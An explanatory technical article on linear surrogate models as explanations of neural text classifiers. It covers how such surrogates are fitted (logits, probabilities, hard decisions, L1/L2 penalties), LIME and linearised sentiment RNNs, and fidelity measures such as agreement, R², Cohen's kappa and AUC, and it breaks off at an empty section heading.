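# Linear surrogate models as explanations of neural text classifiers: fidelity lost and interpretability gained

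## What a linear surrogate of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a sentiment classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The most accurate classifiers are mostly neural networks, and inspecting their millions or billions of learned parameters doesn't reveal why one review was classified as positive and another as negative. A linear surrogate is a simple, readable model that approximates such a network. It is a weighted sum of simple features of the text, often just its words, with weights chosen to match the network's output as closely as possible. To see how the network treats the word "dull", a reader can look up that word's weight. How well the weight describes the network depends on how closely the surrogate's output matches the network's.

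### Scoring a review with a weighted sum

A classifier with two classes computes a number from the text and then applies a threshold to it. The linear version, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set it out, is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is a feature, a measured property of the text. Each w is the weight of that feature, positive if the feature counts towards the positive class and negative if it counts against it. The intercept b is the value of z when every feature is zero. The total z, called the logit, can be any real number, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, the usual threshold, so the decision is "positive" whenever z is above 0. Neural classifiers typically turn a logit into a decision in much the same way, but they compute the logit differently.

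The simplest features are words. A bag of words records which words occur in a text, or how often, and discards their order. Take the review "A great cast, a dull plot and a wonderful ending", and suppose a model with an intercept of −0.2 and these (invented) weights: +1.6 for "great", +1.9 for "wonderful", −2.1 for "dull", −0.3 for "plot", +0.1 for "cast" and zero for everything else. Then

z = −0.2 + 1.6 + 1.9 − 2.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0

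and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the decision is "positive". Without "dull" the logit would be 3.1 and the probability 0.96. The review "A wonderful cast, a great plot and a dull ending" also scores exactly 1.0, because it contains the same words, though anyone who cares about endings would read it as a cooler verdict.

Features can be coarser than words. Jurafsky and Martin score an example review using its counts of words from a list of positive terms (3 in this review) and a list of negative terms (2), along with features for the word "no", pronouns, exclamation marks and the logarithm of the review's length. With their weights, the logit is 0.833 and the probability is 0.70. People want a readable model to reveal things they might not have guessed, such as that length contributes about 2.9 to this logit, and that without it the logit would be −2.1 and the decision negative.

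### Three linear models that are easy to confuse

The formula does not specify where the weights come from. Three quite different objects share this form, and the literature often discusses them together.

| Model | Features | What the fit tries to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear surrogate | Readable properties of the text, such as words | The classifier's outputs |
| Label-trained linear model | Readable properties of the text, such as words | The true labels |
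| Linear probe | The classifier's internal activations | A true label or a linguistic property |

A sarcastic review shows how fitting a linear surrogate differs from training a linear model on labels. Suppose a critic writes "Oh great, another wonderful sequel". The human label is "negative", but the neural classifier misses the sarcasm and outputs a logit of +1.5. Training on labels pushes a linear model towards a negative score for this text, whereas fitting a surrogate pushes it towards +1.5. A perfect surrogate would reproduce every mistake the classifier makes. Fitting it doesn't use the true labels, so unlabelled reviews work as well as labelled ones.

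Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared a linear model trained on labels with a linear surrogate trained on a neural network's predictions, using a regression task, predicting medical insurance costs. On the true costs, the network reached an R² (the share of variance a model reproduces) of 0.87 and the label-trained linear model 0.78. The surrogate matched the network's predictions closely, with an R² of 0.92, but reached only 0.67 on the true costs, which was worse than the label-trained model.

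The direction of that result is expected, because least squares finds the weights that best predict its target. On the data used for fitting, no other linear model with the same features can predict the labels better than the label-trained one. The gap, however, seems too large to be typical. If all the figures came from the same data, a gap of 0.11 would mean that most of the network's remaining error (0.13 of the variance) was a linear function of the inputs, which is odd for a well-trained network. The example proves that the two models can differ, but it is weak evidence of how much they usually do.

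The distinction matters because many published studies compare neural text classifiers with linear models trained on the labels. These comparisons measure how much less accurate a bag-of-words model is on the task, but they don't directly measure how closely such a model could reproduce the neural classifier's predictions. Two models that each classify 90% of reviews correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them if their errors fall on different reviews.

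Linear probes take a different input, the activations of a network's layers (the numbers each layer passes on). *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced them as measuring instruments, like thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear model on the activations of each layer of an image classifier to predict the correct class. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. A probe can also predict something other than the network's own task. In an example from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the network classifies sentiment while the probe predicts parts of speech.

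A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it, a limitation that Belinkov treats as central. In one set of experiments that Belinkov reviews, researchers trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example and was therefore useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' activations.

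Probes should also be kept apart from surrogates because a reader can understand a linear model only if its features mean something to them. The last layer of a typical neural classifier is already a weighted sum of the activations before it, so a linear map from those activations to the logit would match the classifier perfectly. It would still explain nothing, because no reader knows what activation number 412 stands for.

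### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is a single weighted sum meant to hold for all inputs from a given distribution, such as all film reviews on a website. A local surrogate is meant to hold only for variations of one input. For example, the word "funny" may raise a classifier's score for a review of a comedy and lower it for a review of a horror film. Separate local surrogates for the two reviews can give the word different weights, whereas a global surrogate must use the same weight for both.

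The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). Given one review, LIME deletes words at random to produce thousands of variants, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The explanation may contain only a few words, ten in several of the experiments. LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals. It remains popular, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), although repeated runs on the same text can give different explanations.

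Ribeiro and colleagues chose the local problem because they thought it was much easier. A surrogate that is faithful everywhere is also faithful near each review, but one that is faithful near a single review may not be faithful elsewhere, because the words that matter there may hardly matter across the whole collection. *ExplainReduce* (2025) starts with many local surrogates and reduces them to a small set that serves as a global explanation. This set still contains several linear models, so a word like "funny" may still have several weights.

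### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were extracting rules from trained networks by the late 1980s. Many early methods needed a particular network architecture or training procedure, and others assumed that each hidden unit behaves like an on-off switch. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm without these restrictions. TREPAN generates inputs, uses the network as an oracle to label them, and grows a decision tree (a series of branching tests) that approximates the network's classifications. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data in the lower branches, but TREPAN avoids this because it can generate more inputs and label them with the network.

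Craven and Shavlik also distinguished two measures that are still the basis for evaluating surrogates. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the tree classifies correctly, and fidelity is the percentage on which it agrees with the network. On four datasets, covering heart disease, congressional votes and two problems in DNA analysis, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The tree for DNA promoters had the lowest fidelity and an accuracy of 87.6%, so it matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the network's predictions.

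The extracted trees were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the labels by two standard algorithms, in all four domains. On the heart data, the extracted tree was 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% and 74.6% for the other two. Eshbaugh found the reverse with linear models, probably because of how the two kinds of model are fitted. Tree learning is greedy and needs a lot of data, so an oracle that can label as many examples as needed helps it a good deal. Least squares already finds the best linear fit to the labels it has. Whether a surrogate predicts the true labels better than a model trained directly on them therefore has to be tested, and is a separate question from whether it is a good surrogate.

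A second line of work copied models to save memory and computation. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, wanted to replace ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers with a model small enough for a handheld device or a hearing aid. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the approach as distillation, which trains a small network to match the probabilities of a large one. In handwritten digit recognition, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

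Part of the benefit comes from the extra information in a probability. Reviews with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 are both labelled "positive", so a model trained only on those decisions can't learn that the first was a close call. Surrogate methods took this idea from distillation, along with the choice of which classifier output to fit, but they have a different purpose. A distilled network is meant for deployment, so it can be as opaque as its teacher.

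In 2016, LIME revived the practice of explaining a model by training an interpretable one to copy its outputs, and text was one of its main applications. Ribeiro and colleagues count TREPAN among the forerunners of this approach. They objected that such work did not account for the limits of human attention, so an "explanation" could be a linear model with thousands of non-zero weights.

### Readable weights, on one condition

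That complaint applies to global surrogates built on words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words means 10,000 weights, more than anyone can hold in mind. But anyone can sort the weights or look up a suspicious word, and the score of a single review involves only the weights of the words it contains, plus the intercept. The weights and intercept describe the surrogate completely, while an account of a neural network in ordinary language is always incomplete.

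The weights belong to the surrogate, so they describe the classifier only as far as the two models agree. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) applies the same condition to decision trees: reasoning about the tree counts as reasoning about the black box only if the tree's fidelity is high enough.

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) made it an explicit rule for text to measure a surrogate's fidelity before interpreting any feature. They trained six neural models, built on the language model DeBERTa, to score school essays, and described each essay by 61 features such as sentence length and vocabulary. They then fitted simpler models to DeBERTa's scores rather than the human scores. Linear regressions on averages or factors of the features explained between 26% and 86% of the variance in DeBERTa's scores, depending on the grouping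 method and the DeBERTa model. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are not linear, explained 81% to 95%, and Hemenway and Wolfe based their interpretation on these.

The comparison does not show how much fidelity is lost to linearity alone. The forests received all 61 features individually, while the regressions received at most ten summaries of them, and the study included no linear regression on the full set. This puts the regressions at a disadvantage, but their figures are also inflated because they come from the same essays used for fitting. Coefficients do not show how much of the variance a regression reproduces, so a regression at the low end of the range, 26%, can look as trustworthy as one that reproduces 86%.

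*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies surrogates in another sense, open language models that stand in for closed ones. It measures whether the models give similar predictions and whether their predictions shift in similar ways when someone changes the input. The first kind of agreement can be high while the second is low. Similarly, a linear surrogate of a sentiment classifier may match the classifier on ordinary reviews but respond quite differently when a word is removed.

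Suppose the neural classifier gives the review with the great cast and the dull plot a logit of 2.2, and its surrogate uses the weights from the worked example. The surrogate's logit is 1.0, and a reader can trace all of it to individual words and the intercept. The surrogate leaves the remaining 1.2 unexplained. This difference may arise because the weights were badly chosen, or because the classifier responds to word order in a way that no list of word weights could reproduce.

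## Fitting one linear map to a neural classifier's outputs

Fitting a linear surrogate finds the weights with the smallest error for a given set of texts, set of features and error measure, so it can remove only the error that comes from badly chosen weights. The analyst has to choose all three, and different choices can give the same word quite different weights, even ones with opposite signs.

### Texts, outputs and features

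Fitting the surrogate starts with a set of query texts to run through the classifier. According to lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024), these can be the classifier's training data or a new dataset. New texts are better where available. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones and found that this works best with many more unlabelled examples than there are in the original training set. They also advise against reusing the training examples, because the original network is most likely to have overfitted on them. For image recognition, they added a million unlabelled pictures to 50,000 training pictures. Unlabelled text is usually easy to find. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, used reviews without true labels to fit a linear surrogate to the predictions of BERT, a pretrained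 language model that they had adapted to detect fake hotel reviews.

The next step is to record the classifier's output for each text. If the classifier returns a probability p, the logit is log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a logit of 9.2, but if it is rounded to 1, it has no finite logit. When the classifier is a closed language model, *Surrogate Fidelity* uses the log-odds of the possible answers, which are available if the provider reveals the log-probabilities of output tokens. Some services return only a decision, which limits the choice of target.

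Each text then becomes a row of features. A bag-of-words feature can be 0 or 1, a count, or a TF-IDF value, which is higher for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the collection. Phrases, embeddings or concepts can replace words without changing the rest of the procedure. Weights on 0/1 features are easy to read, but weights on TF-IDF features are harder. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that the usual version of TF-IDF divides every value by the length of the vector, so deleting one word changes the values of all the others.

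### Three targets for the same weighted sum

For query text i, let sᵢ be the classifier's logit, pᵢ its probability, and dᵢ its decision, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Let zᵢ be the surrogate's logit, the weighted sum plus the intercept. Three objectives are in common use, and fitting means finding the weights and intercept that minimise one of them:

- Logistic fit to hard decisions: −Σ [dᵢ log σ(zᵢ) + (1 − dᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢ))]
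- Cross-entropy against probabilities: −Σ [pᵢ log σ(zᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢ))]
- Least squares on logits: Σ (sᵢ − zᵢ)²

When the features are 0/1 and nothing penalises the weights, setting the derivatives to zero shows that each fit matches an average over the query texts containing any given vocabulary word, such as "dull". Least squares makes the surrogate's average logit on these texts equal the classifier's. Cross-entropy does the same for the average probability. A fit to hard decisions makes the surrogate's average probability equal the share of these texts that the classifier calls positive.

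The weights therefore mean different things, although all of them are in units of the surrogate's logit. A least-squares weight of −2 for "dull" means that, in the best linear summary, the classifier's logit is 2 lower when the word is present and the other words stay the same. A cross-entropy weight means something similar but depends mostly on texts near the threshold. Logits of 5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, so predicting one in place of the other adds very little to the cross-entropy but 9 to the squared error. Predicting a logit of −0.5 in place of 0.5 reverses the decision but adds only 1 to the squared error. A weight fitted to hard decisions measures how consistently a word goes with one decision, and is a poor measure of how far the word moves the score.

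Ba and Caruana got better results from least squares on logits than from squared error on probabilities or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for fixed targets has the same minimum as cross-entropy. Their mimics were neural networks and could come close to very large logits. A linear surrogate can't match every output, so it matters more which errors the loss penalises most. Part of their argument concerns classifiers with several classes, where different sets of logits can give identical probabilities. With two classes, an unrounded probability determines the logit exactly, so choosing between logits and probabilities only changes which errors are penalised most.

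### A fit with four words

Suppose the vocabulary is "great", "dull", "funny" and "horror", and the classifier computes its logit by a rule that the person fitting the surrogate cannot see. It starts at 0.3, adds 2 for "great", subtracts 2 for "dull", adds 1.5 for "funny", subtracts 0.5 for "horror", and subtracts another 2 if "funny" and "horror" occur together. "Funny" therefore raises the score by 1.5 in most reviews and lowers it by 0.5 in reviews that mention horror. The eight query texts contain these words:

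| Vocabulary words in the text | Classifier's logit | Least-squares surrogate's logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| great, dull | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| great, funny | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| great, horror | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| dull, funny | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| dull, horror | −2.2 | −2.7 |
| funny, horror | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| all four | −0.7 | −0.2 |

Because each word occurs in half of the texts and each pair in a quarter of them, the least-squares weight of a word is the average logit of the texts with it minus the average of the texts without it. For "funny" the averages are 0.55 and 0.05, so the weight is 0.5. The other weights are 2 for "great", −2 for "dull" and −1.5 for "horror", and the intercept is 0.8. The surrogate is off by exactly 0.5 on every text because no weighted sum of the four words can reproduce the extra penalty for "funny" and "horror" together. It still assigns all eight texts to the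 same class as the classifier does.

Fitting hard decisions to the same texts has no finite solution, because a weighted sum can separate the four positive texts from the four negative ones perfectly, and doubling all its weights then always reduces the loss. A penalty on large weights makes the solution finite. The hard-decision fit in the table uses half the sum of the squared weights as its penalty, and the other two fits have no penalty.

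| Weight | Least squares on logits | Cross-entropy on probabilities | Hard decisions with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| intercept | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| great | 2.00 | 1.81 | 0.67 |
| dull | −2.00 | −1.81 | −0.67 |
| funny | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.67 |
| horror | −1.50 | −1.43 | −0.67 |

A surrogate fitted to the classifier's hard decisions gives "funny" the same negative weight as "dull". Three of the four texts containing "funny" are only narrowly negative, while the fourth has a logit of 3.8, but the hard decisions don't include these margins. A penalty one-tenth as large would raise all the weights to about 2.1 in absolute value and leave "funny" negative. All three surrogates agree with the classifier on all eight texts, so a reader can't use agreement on those texts to decide which sign to believe.

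### Penalties, correlated words and held-out texts

A penalty is also necessary for real vocabularies because a weighted sum over 10,000 words, fitted to 5,000 query texts, can usually match every output exactly and still predict poorly on a new text. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the general aim as minimising infidelity plus λ times complexity. For linear surrogates, the complexity term is usually the sum of the absolute weights (L1) or of the squared weights (L2). L1 sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list to read, while L2 shrinks the weights but rarely removes any.

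L1 and L2 penalties treat correlated words differently. Suppose "special" and "effects" always occur together and the pair raises the classifier's logit by 1. L2 splits the weight equally, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, whereas 1² + 0² = 1. The L1 penalty is the same for every split into two non-negative weights. In real data, where such words occur together almost always, L1 tends to keep the slightly more predictive word and drop the other. A reader might conclude from the L1 weights that the classifier ignores "special", or from the L2 weights that it responds to both words. If the query texts never separate the two words, they support neither conclusion. A surrogate has an advantage over a label-trained linear model here, because one can write texts containing only "special" or only "effects" and run the classifier on them without needing human labels.

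L2 also shrinks rare words more than common ones. If the other weights stay fixed and λ is 1, a word that occurs in a single query text keeps half of its unpenalised least-squares weight, while a word in 1,000 texts keeps 99.9%. A small weight may therefore reflect rarity rather than a weak effect. This matters little in LIME because it uses a λ of 1 with 5,000 variants of the text by default, and a typical document has only a few dozen distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore treat the penalty as zero.

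The usual way to choose λ is to fit the surrogate with several values and keep the one with the smallest error on held-out validation texts. Fidelity is then measured on a separate set of test texts. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) recommend this three-way split for local surrogates too. They note that, to their knowledge, implementations of LIME omit it and can overfit to a small number of variants.

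The four-word example shows why held-out texts matter. On the other eight combinations of the four words, the surrogates fitted to logits and to probabilities again make the same decision as the classifier every time. The surrogate fitted to hard decisions gives a logit of exactly 0 to six of the eight, including "funny" alone, for which the classifier's logit is 1.8.

The weights also vary from one sample of query texts to another, even though a classifier normally gives the same text the same logit every time. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that nonlinearity alone can cause this, because fitting a straight line to different sets of points on a curve gives different lines. Textbook standard errors treat the curvature as random noise and can be too large or too small. In the paper's regression on homelessness in Los Angeles, robust standard errors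 were between 0.58 and 1.84 times the textbook ones. Resampling the query texts and refitting the surrogate shows more reliably how stable a weight is.

### How the choice of texts changes the weights

Collecting more texts of the same kind makes the weights more stable, but they still depend on the kind of text. In the four-word example, "horror" appears in half of the query texts. If it instead appears in a share q of them, and the texts are otherwise balanced as before, the least-squares weight of "funny" is 1.5 − 2q. For the same classifier, the weight is therefore 1.3 on a site where one review in ten mentions horror and −0.3 on a horror site where nine in ten do. On the first site, the surrogate's error is 0.1 for ordinary reviews and 0.9 for horror reviews, because least squares fits common texts more closely than rare ones. An error of 0.9 is enough to reverse the decision for two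 of the four kinds of horror review in the table.

Buja and colleagues prove that the best linear weights depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function they approximate is nonlinear. *Models as Approximations I* covers least squares, and *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the idea to other types of regression, including logistic regression. Neural text classifiers are nonlinear, so a report of a word's weight is incomplete unless it names the kind of text the surrogate was fitted to. A classifier may score "sick" as negative in "we were both sick after the fish" and as positive in "that guitar solo was sick". A surrogate fitted to restaurant reviews would probably give the word a negative weight, and one fitted to tweets about concerts a positive one.

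A surrogate's fidelity can change as well as its weights. Eshbaugh tested this with house prices, not text, by fitting a network and its linear surrogate to the middle 80% of the income distribution. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for both that middle range and the highest incomes, but only 29% for the lowest incomes.

Deleting words produces a different and unusual distribution of texts. LIME chooses how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then removes every occurrence of that many words. The average variant therefore lacks about half of the review's distinct words. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), classifiers built on four language models distinguished word-deleted texts from real ones with an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with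 only 0.56 to 0.76 when whole sentences were deleted. A surrogate fitted to word-deleted texts largely describes how the classifier handles fragments that nobody would write.

Even with the same variants, changing how they are weighted can change the explanation. In LIME, a bandwidth parameter controls how quickly a variant's influence declines with its distance from the original. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" has a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. More natural variants seem to improve fidelity. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) uses realistic neighbouring texts and reports higher local fidelity than LIME across various settings.

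Deletion is still appropriate when the question is what happens if parts of a text are missing. *ContextCite* (2024) estimates which parts of a context a language model relied on for its answer. It removes parts of the context in 256 combinations and fits a linear surrogate to a logit computed from the probability of the answer. The fit is broadly faithful on one summarisation benchmark and two question-answering benchmarks, but each surrogate is local and describes only the context it was fitted to.

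Han and colleagues prove that, unless the classifier is itself linear in the features, a linear explanation that is accurate on one set of inputs will be inaccurate on some other set, whatever queries it was fitted to. Its worst error on that other set will be at least as large as that of the best linear model over all inputs. It is therefore sensible to fit a global surrogate to the kind of inputs the reader is asking about, such as last year's reviews or next year's tweets.

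### Linearising the network

Weights can also come from the network's derivatives. Linearising the network means calculating how fast its output changes with each input at a chosen point, and using these rates as weights. This requires access to the network's gradients. Because words are discrete, the derivatives are usually taken with respect to the vectors that represent them. If "funny" in the four-word rule can vary continuously between 0 and 1, the derivative with respect to "funny" is 1.5 at any text without "horror" and −0.5 at any text with "horror". Least squares instead gives "funny" a weight of 0.5, which is an average over the query texts.

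Han and colleagues show that fitting a linear model to slightly perturbed copies of one input, by matching the classifier's slopes instead of its outputs, yields the classifier's gradient in the limit as the perturbations shrink to zero. A gradient is therefore an extremely local surrogate, and there is no reason to expect it to hold across a whole collection of reviews.

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) compared fitting additive models to networks' outputs by least squares with averaging gradient-based contributions over the training data. They used tabular data. Additive models are more flexible than linear surrogates because each feature contributes through a curve instead of a single weight. On loan data, the typical error in reproducing the network's scores was 1.74 for the fitted model and 5.93 for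 the averaged gradients. On credit data the errors were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.16, possibly because many of the feature curves were nearly straight. The gap was largest for a small network, where the fitted model's error was 1.1 and the averaged gradients' was 35.4. In that network, 99% of the gradients lay between −5.6 and 6, but 16 were larger than 1,000 in absolute value. A few gradients this large can badly distort the average even if the network's outputs stay moderate.

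### Linearised sentiment networks

The best-known linearisation of text classifiers is in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), published when recurrent networks were still a standard choice for sentiment classification. A recurrent network reads a review word by word, updates a hidden state (a long list of numbers) after each word, and classifies the review from the final state. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network, including the widely used LSTM (long short-term memory), on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

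They first looked for fixed points, hidden states that barely change when the network receives an empty input, and found about 500 for each architecture. These points lay roughly along a line. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the line, and negative words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other. Neutral words hardly moved it, so the state stayed roughly in place between informative words.

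Near a fixed point h*, the linear approximation of one update is

hₜ − h* ≈ A(hₜ₋₁ − h*) + Bxₜ

where xₜ is the vector for the current word, and A and B contain the derivatives of the update with respect to the previous state and the word. If a review starts at the fixed point, repeating this step makes the final state a sum of separate contributions, one per word. A word followed by k others contributes AᵏBx. In most directions, multiplying by A again and again shrinks the contribution quickly, so the network forgets it. Along the line, A multiplies by almost exactly 1, and a contribution persists with a time constant of around 1,000 words. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the first word of such a review would keep about 84% of its effect at the end. In the next two slowest directions, with time constants of around 100 words, it would keep about 17%.

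In this approximation, a word contributes nearly the same amount wherever it appears, much as in a bag-of-words model. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases the network mainly added up positive and negative words along a single direction. They found the same mechanism across architectures and datasets, but suspected that a further mechanism handled phrases such as "not bad". A 2020 follow-up investigated this.

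The linear equation predicted single steps well, with a relative error of about 10% when it started from the LSTM's true state and used the nearest fixed point. When the linear system ran on its own for many words, these errors accumulated and its path diverged from the LSTM's. The linearised LSTM was a much worse classifier than the original, although the paper gives no figure for this.

A linear model trained directly on the true labels was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. Maheswaranathan and colleagues inferred that the linearised network failed because approximation errors accumulated, not because linear models are too weak for the task. That inference is reasonable, but the directly trained model was not a surrogate of the LSTM, since it didn't learn from the LSTM's outputs. The paper doesn't specify which linear model this was, and the bag-of-words results in its appendix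 show different gaps. The bag of words was less accurate than the LSTM on Yelp (93.37% against 95.05%) and more accurate on IMDB (88.53% against 86.93%).

These accuracies don't establish how faithful a bag-of-words surrogate would be. On Yelp, even the label-trained model and the LSTM could agree on anywhere from 88.4% to 98.3% of the reviews. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report no linear model fitted to the LSTM's own outputs. A least-squares fit to its logits, using the same inputs as the linearised network (each word together with its position), would have had a squared error no larger than the linearised network's on the reviews used for fitting, because least squares minimises that error over all linear maps of those inputs, including the linearised network.

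## Measuring fidelity with agreement, explained variance and AUC

A surrogate can rank texts in nearly the same order as the classifier and still make different decisions on many of them. Whether it counts as faithful depends on the measure, and authors use the word "fidelity" for several. In *ExplainReduce*, fidelity is an average loss, so lower values are better. *Learning to Explain* (2025), which fits surrogates to language models that classify texts, measures how often the surrogate and the language model agree but calls this accuracy, which usually means how often a model matches the true labels.

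### Four measures on five texts

Take n test texts that played no part in the fitting. For text i, let sᵢ again be the classifier's logit, dᵢ its decision (1 or 0) and zᵢ the surrogate's logit, and let yᵢ be the true label. Most published figures are versions of these four:

- Agreement rate: the share of texts for which zᵢ > 0 exactly when dᵢ = 1
- R² on logits: 1 − Σ(sᵢ − zᵢ)² / Σ(sᵢ − s̄)², where s̄ is the classifier's average logit
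- Fidelity AUC: the average of c(i, j) over all pairs in which the classifier calls text i positive and text j negative, where c is 1 if zᵢ > zⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise
- AUC gap: AUC(s, y) − AUC(z, y), where each AUC is the same kind of average, but the true labels determine which texts are positive

The agreement rate, which is what Craven and Shavlik meant by fidelity, measures how often the surrogate makes the same decision as the classifier. R² measures how much of the variation in the classifier's logits the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate no better than always predicting the classifier's average logit, and negative for anything worse. Replacing the logits with σ(sᵢ) and σ(zᵢ) gives R² on probabilities. Fidelity AUC is the chance that the surrogate scores a random text the classifier labels positive higher than a random text the classifier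 labels negative. The AUC gap requires true labels and measures how much worse the surrogate would do at the classifier's task.

Suppose a classifier and its surrogate give five texts these (invented) logits:

| Text | Classifier's decision | Classifier's logit | Surrogate's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | positive | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| B | positive | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C | positive | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | negative | −0.5 | 0.3 |
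| E | negative | −2.0 | −1.5 |

Three positive and two negative decisions make six pairs. The surrogate ranks all of them correctly except one, where it scores C below D, so its fidelity AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the threshold at zero, it reverses the classifier's decisions on C and D, so the agreement rate is 3 out of 5. R² is 0.84 on logits and 0.82 on probabilities. This surrogate might be good enough for learning roughly how the classifier scores texts, but it isn't good enough for predicting its decisions.

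### Agreement depends on class balance and accuracy

Calling every text positive would also match the classifier on three of the five texts. In a mailbox where the classifier marks 3% of messages as spam, always answering "not spam" agrees with it 97% of the time. An agreement rate therefore means little without the share of texts in the classifier's more frequent class. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a held-out agreement of about 0.80 between a linear surrogate and a language model's choices. That would be a good result if the model chose its two options equally often, but no better than a constant answer if it chose one of them 80% of the time.

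Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), corrects for this. Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two models decided independently, each keeping its own rate of positive labels. In the five-text example both models call three texts positive, so pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and κ is 0.17. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two automatic judges of language models' reasoning agreed on 56.5% of 2,034 cases of one type, with a κ of 0.06. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that kappa also depends on how often each model gives each answer, and that differences between the models' rates limit how high it can go.

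Accurate models also tend to agree with each other. With two classes, two models that are each 90% accurate and make their errors independently agree on 82% of texts, even if neither was trained on the other's output. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. They therefore recommend a control, which for surrogates would mean fitting a second surrogate to a different, independently trained classifier. If the second surrogate agrees with the original classifier as often as the first does, the agreement comes from accuracy on the task.

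Stanton and colleagues trained neural networks to copy other neural networks, mostly on images, and found large disagreements even when the copy had the same architecture as the original. One cause was that training failed to find the best copy. This problem hardly applies to a linear surrogate, because all three objectives in common use are convex and a standard solver finds their minimum. Poor fidelity on the texts used for fitting therefore has to come from the features, the penalty or the choice of objective.

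### R² can mostly measure the difference between the classes

R² can also overstate a surrogate's fidelity. Suppose a classifier gives positive reviews an average logit of 4 and equally common negative reviews an average of −4, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A surrogate that outputs only 4 or −4, always with the right sign, has an R² of 0.94, even though it can't show why the classifier scores one positive review higher than another.

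Real data show the same effect. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared the log-odds that pairs of language models gave to yes-or-no questions. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 when the questions were split by correct answer. Much of the overall agreement was therefore about whether the answer was yes or no. Neither model is a linear surrogate, but the same calculation applies to one.

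A squared correlation is also more lenient than R², because it doesn't change if someone rescales the surrogate's scores. In the five-text example, doubling all of the surrogate's logits leaves the squared correlation at 0.89, while R² falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The squared correlation is adequate for comparing the relative sizes of weights, but not for claiming that "dull" lowers the classifier's logit by 2.

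An average error in logits is often easier to judge than explained variance (R²). *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports both for surrogates of 32 medical models. The surrogates written by a language model had a mean R² of 0.976 on log-odds and a mean absolute error of 0.126. They were least faithful for neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.923 and a mean absolute error of 0.269. An error of 0.269 moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.57, which could matter a good deal for a patient near a treatment threshold. These figures don't show what a plain weighted sum would achieve on text, because the data were not text and the surrogates were long formulas, with a median of 128 terms that included products of two variables.

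### AUC ignores the threshold and the calibration

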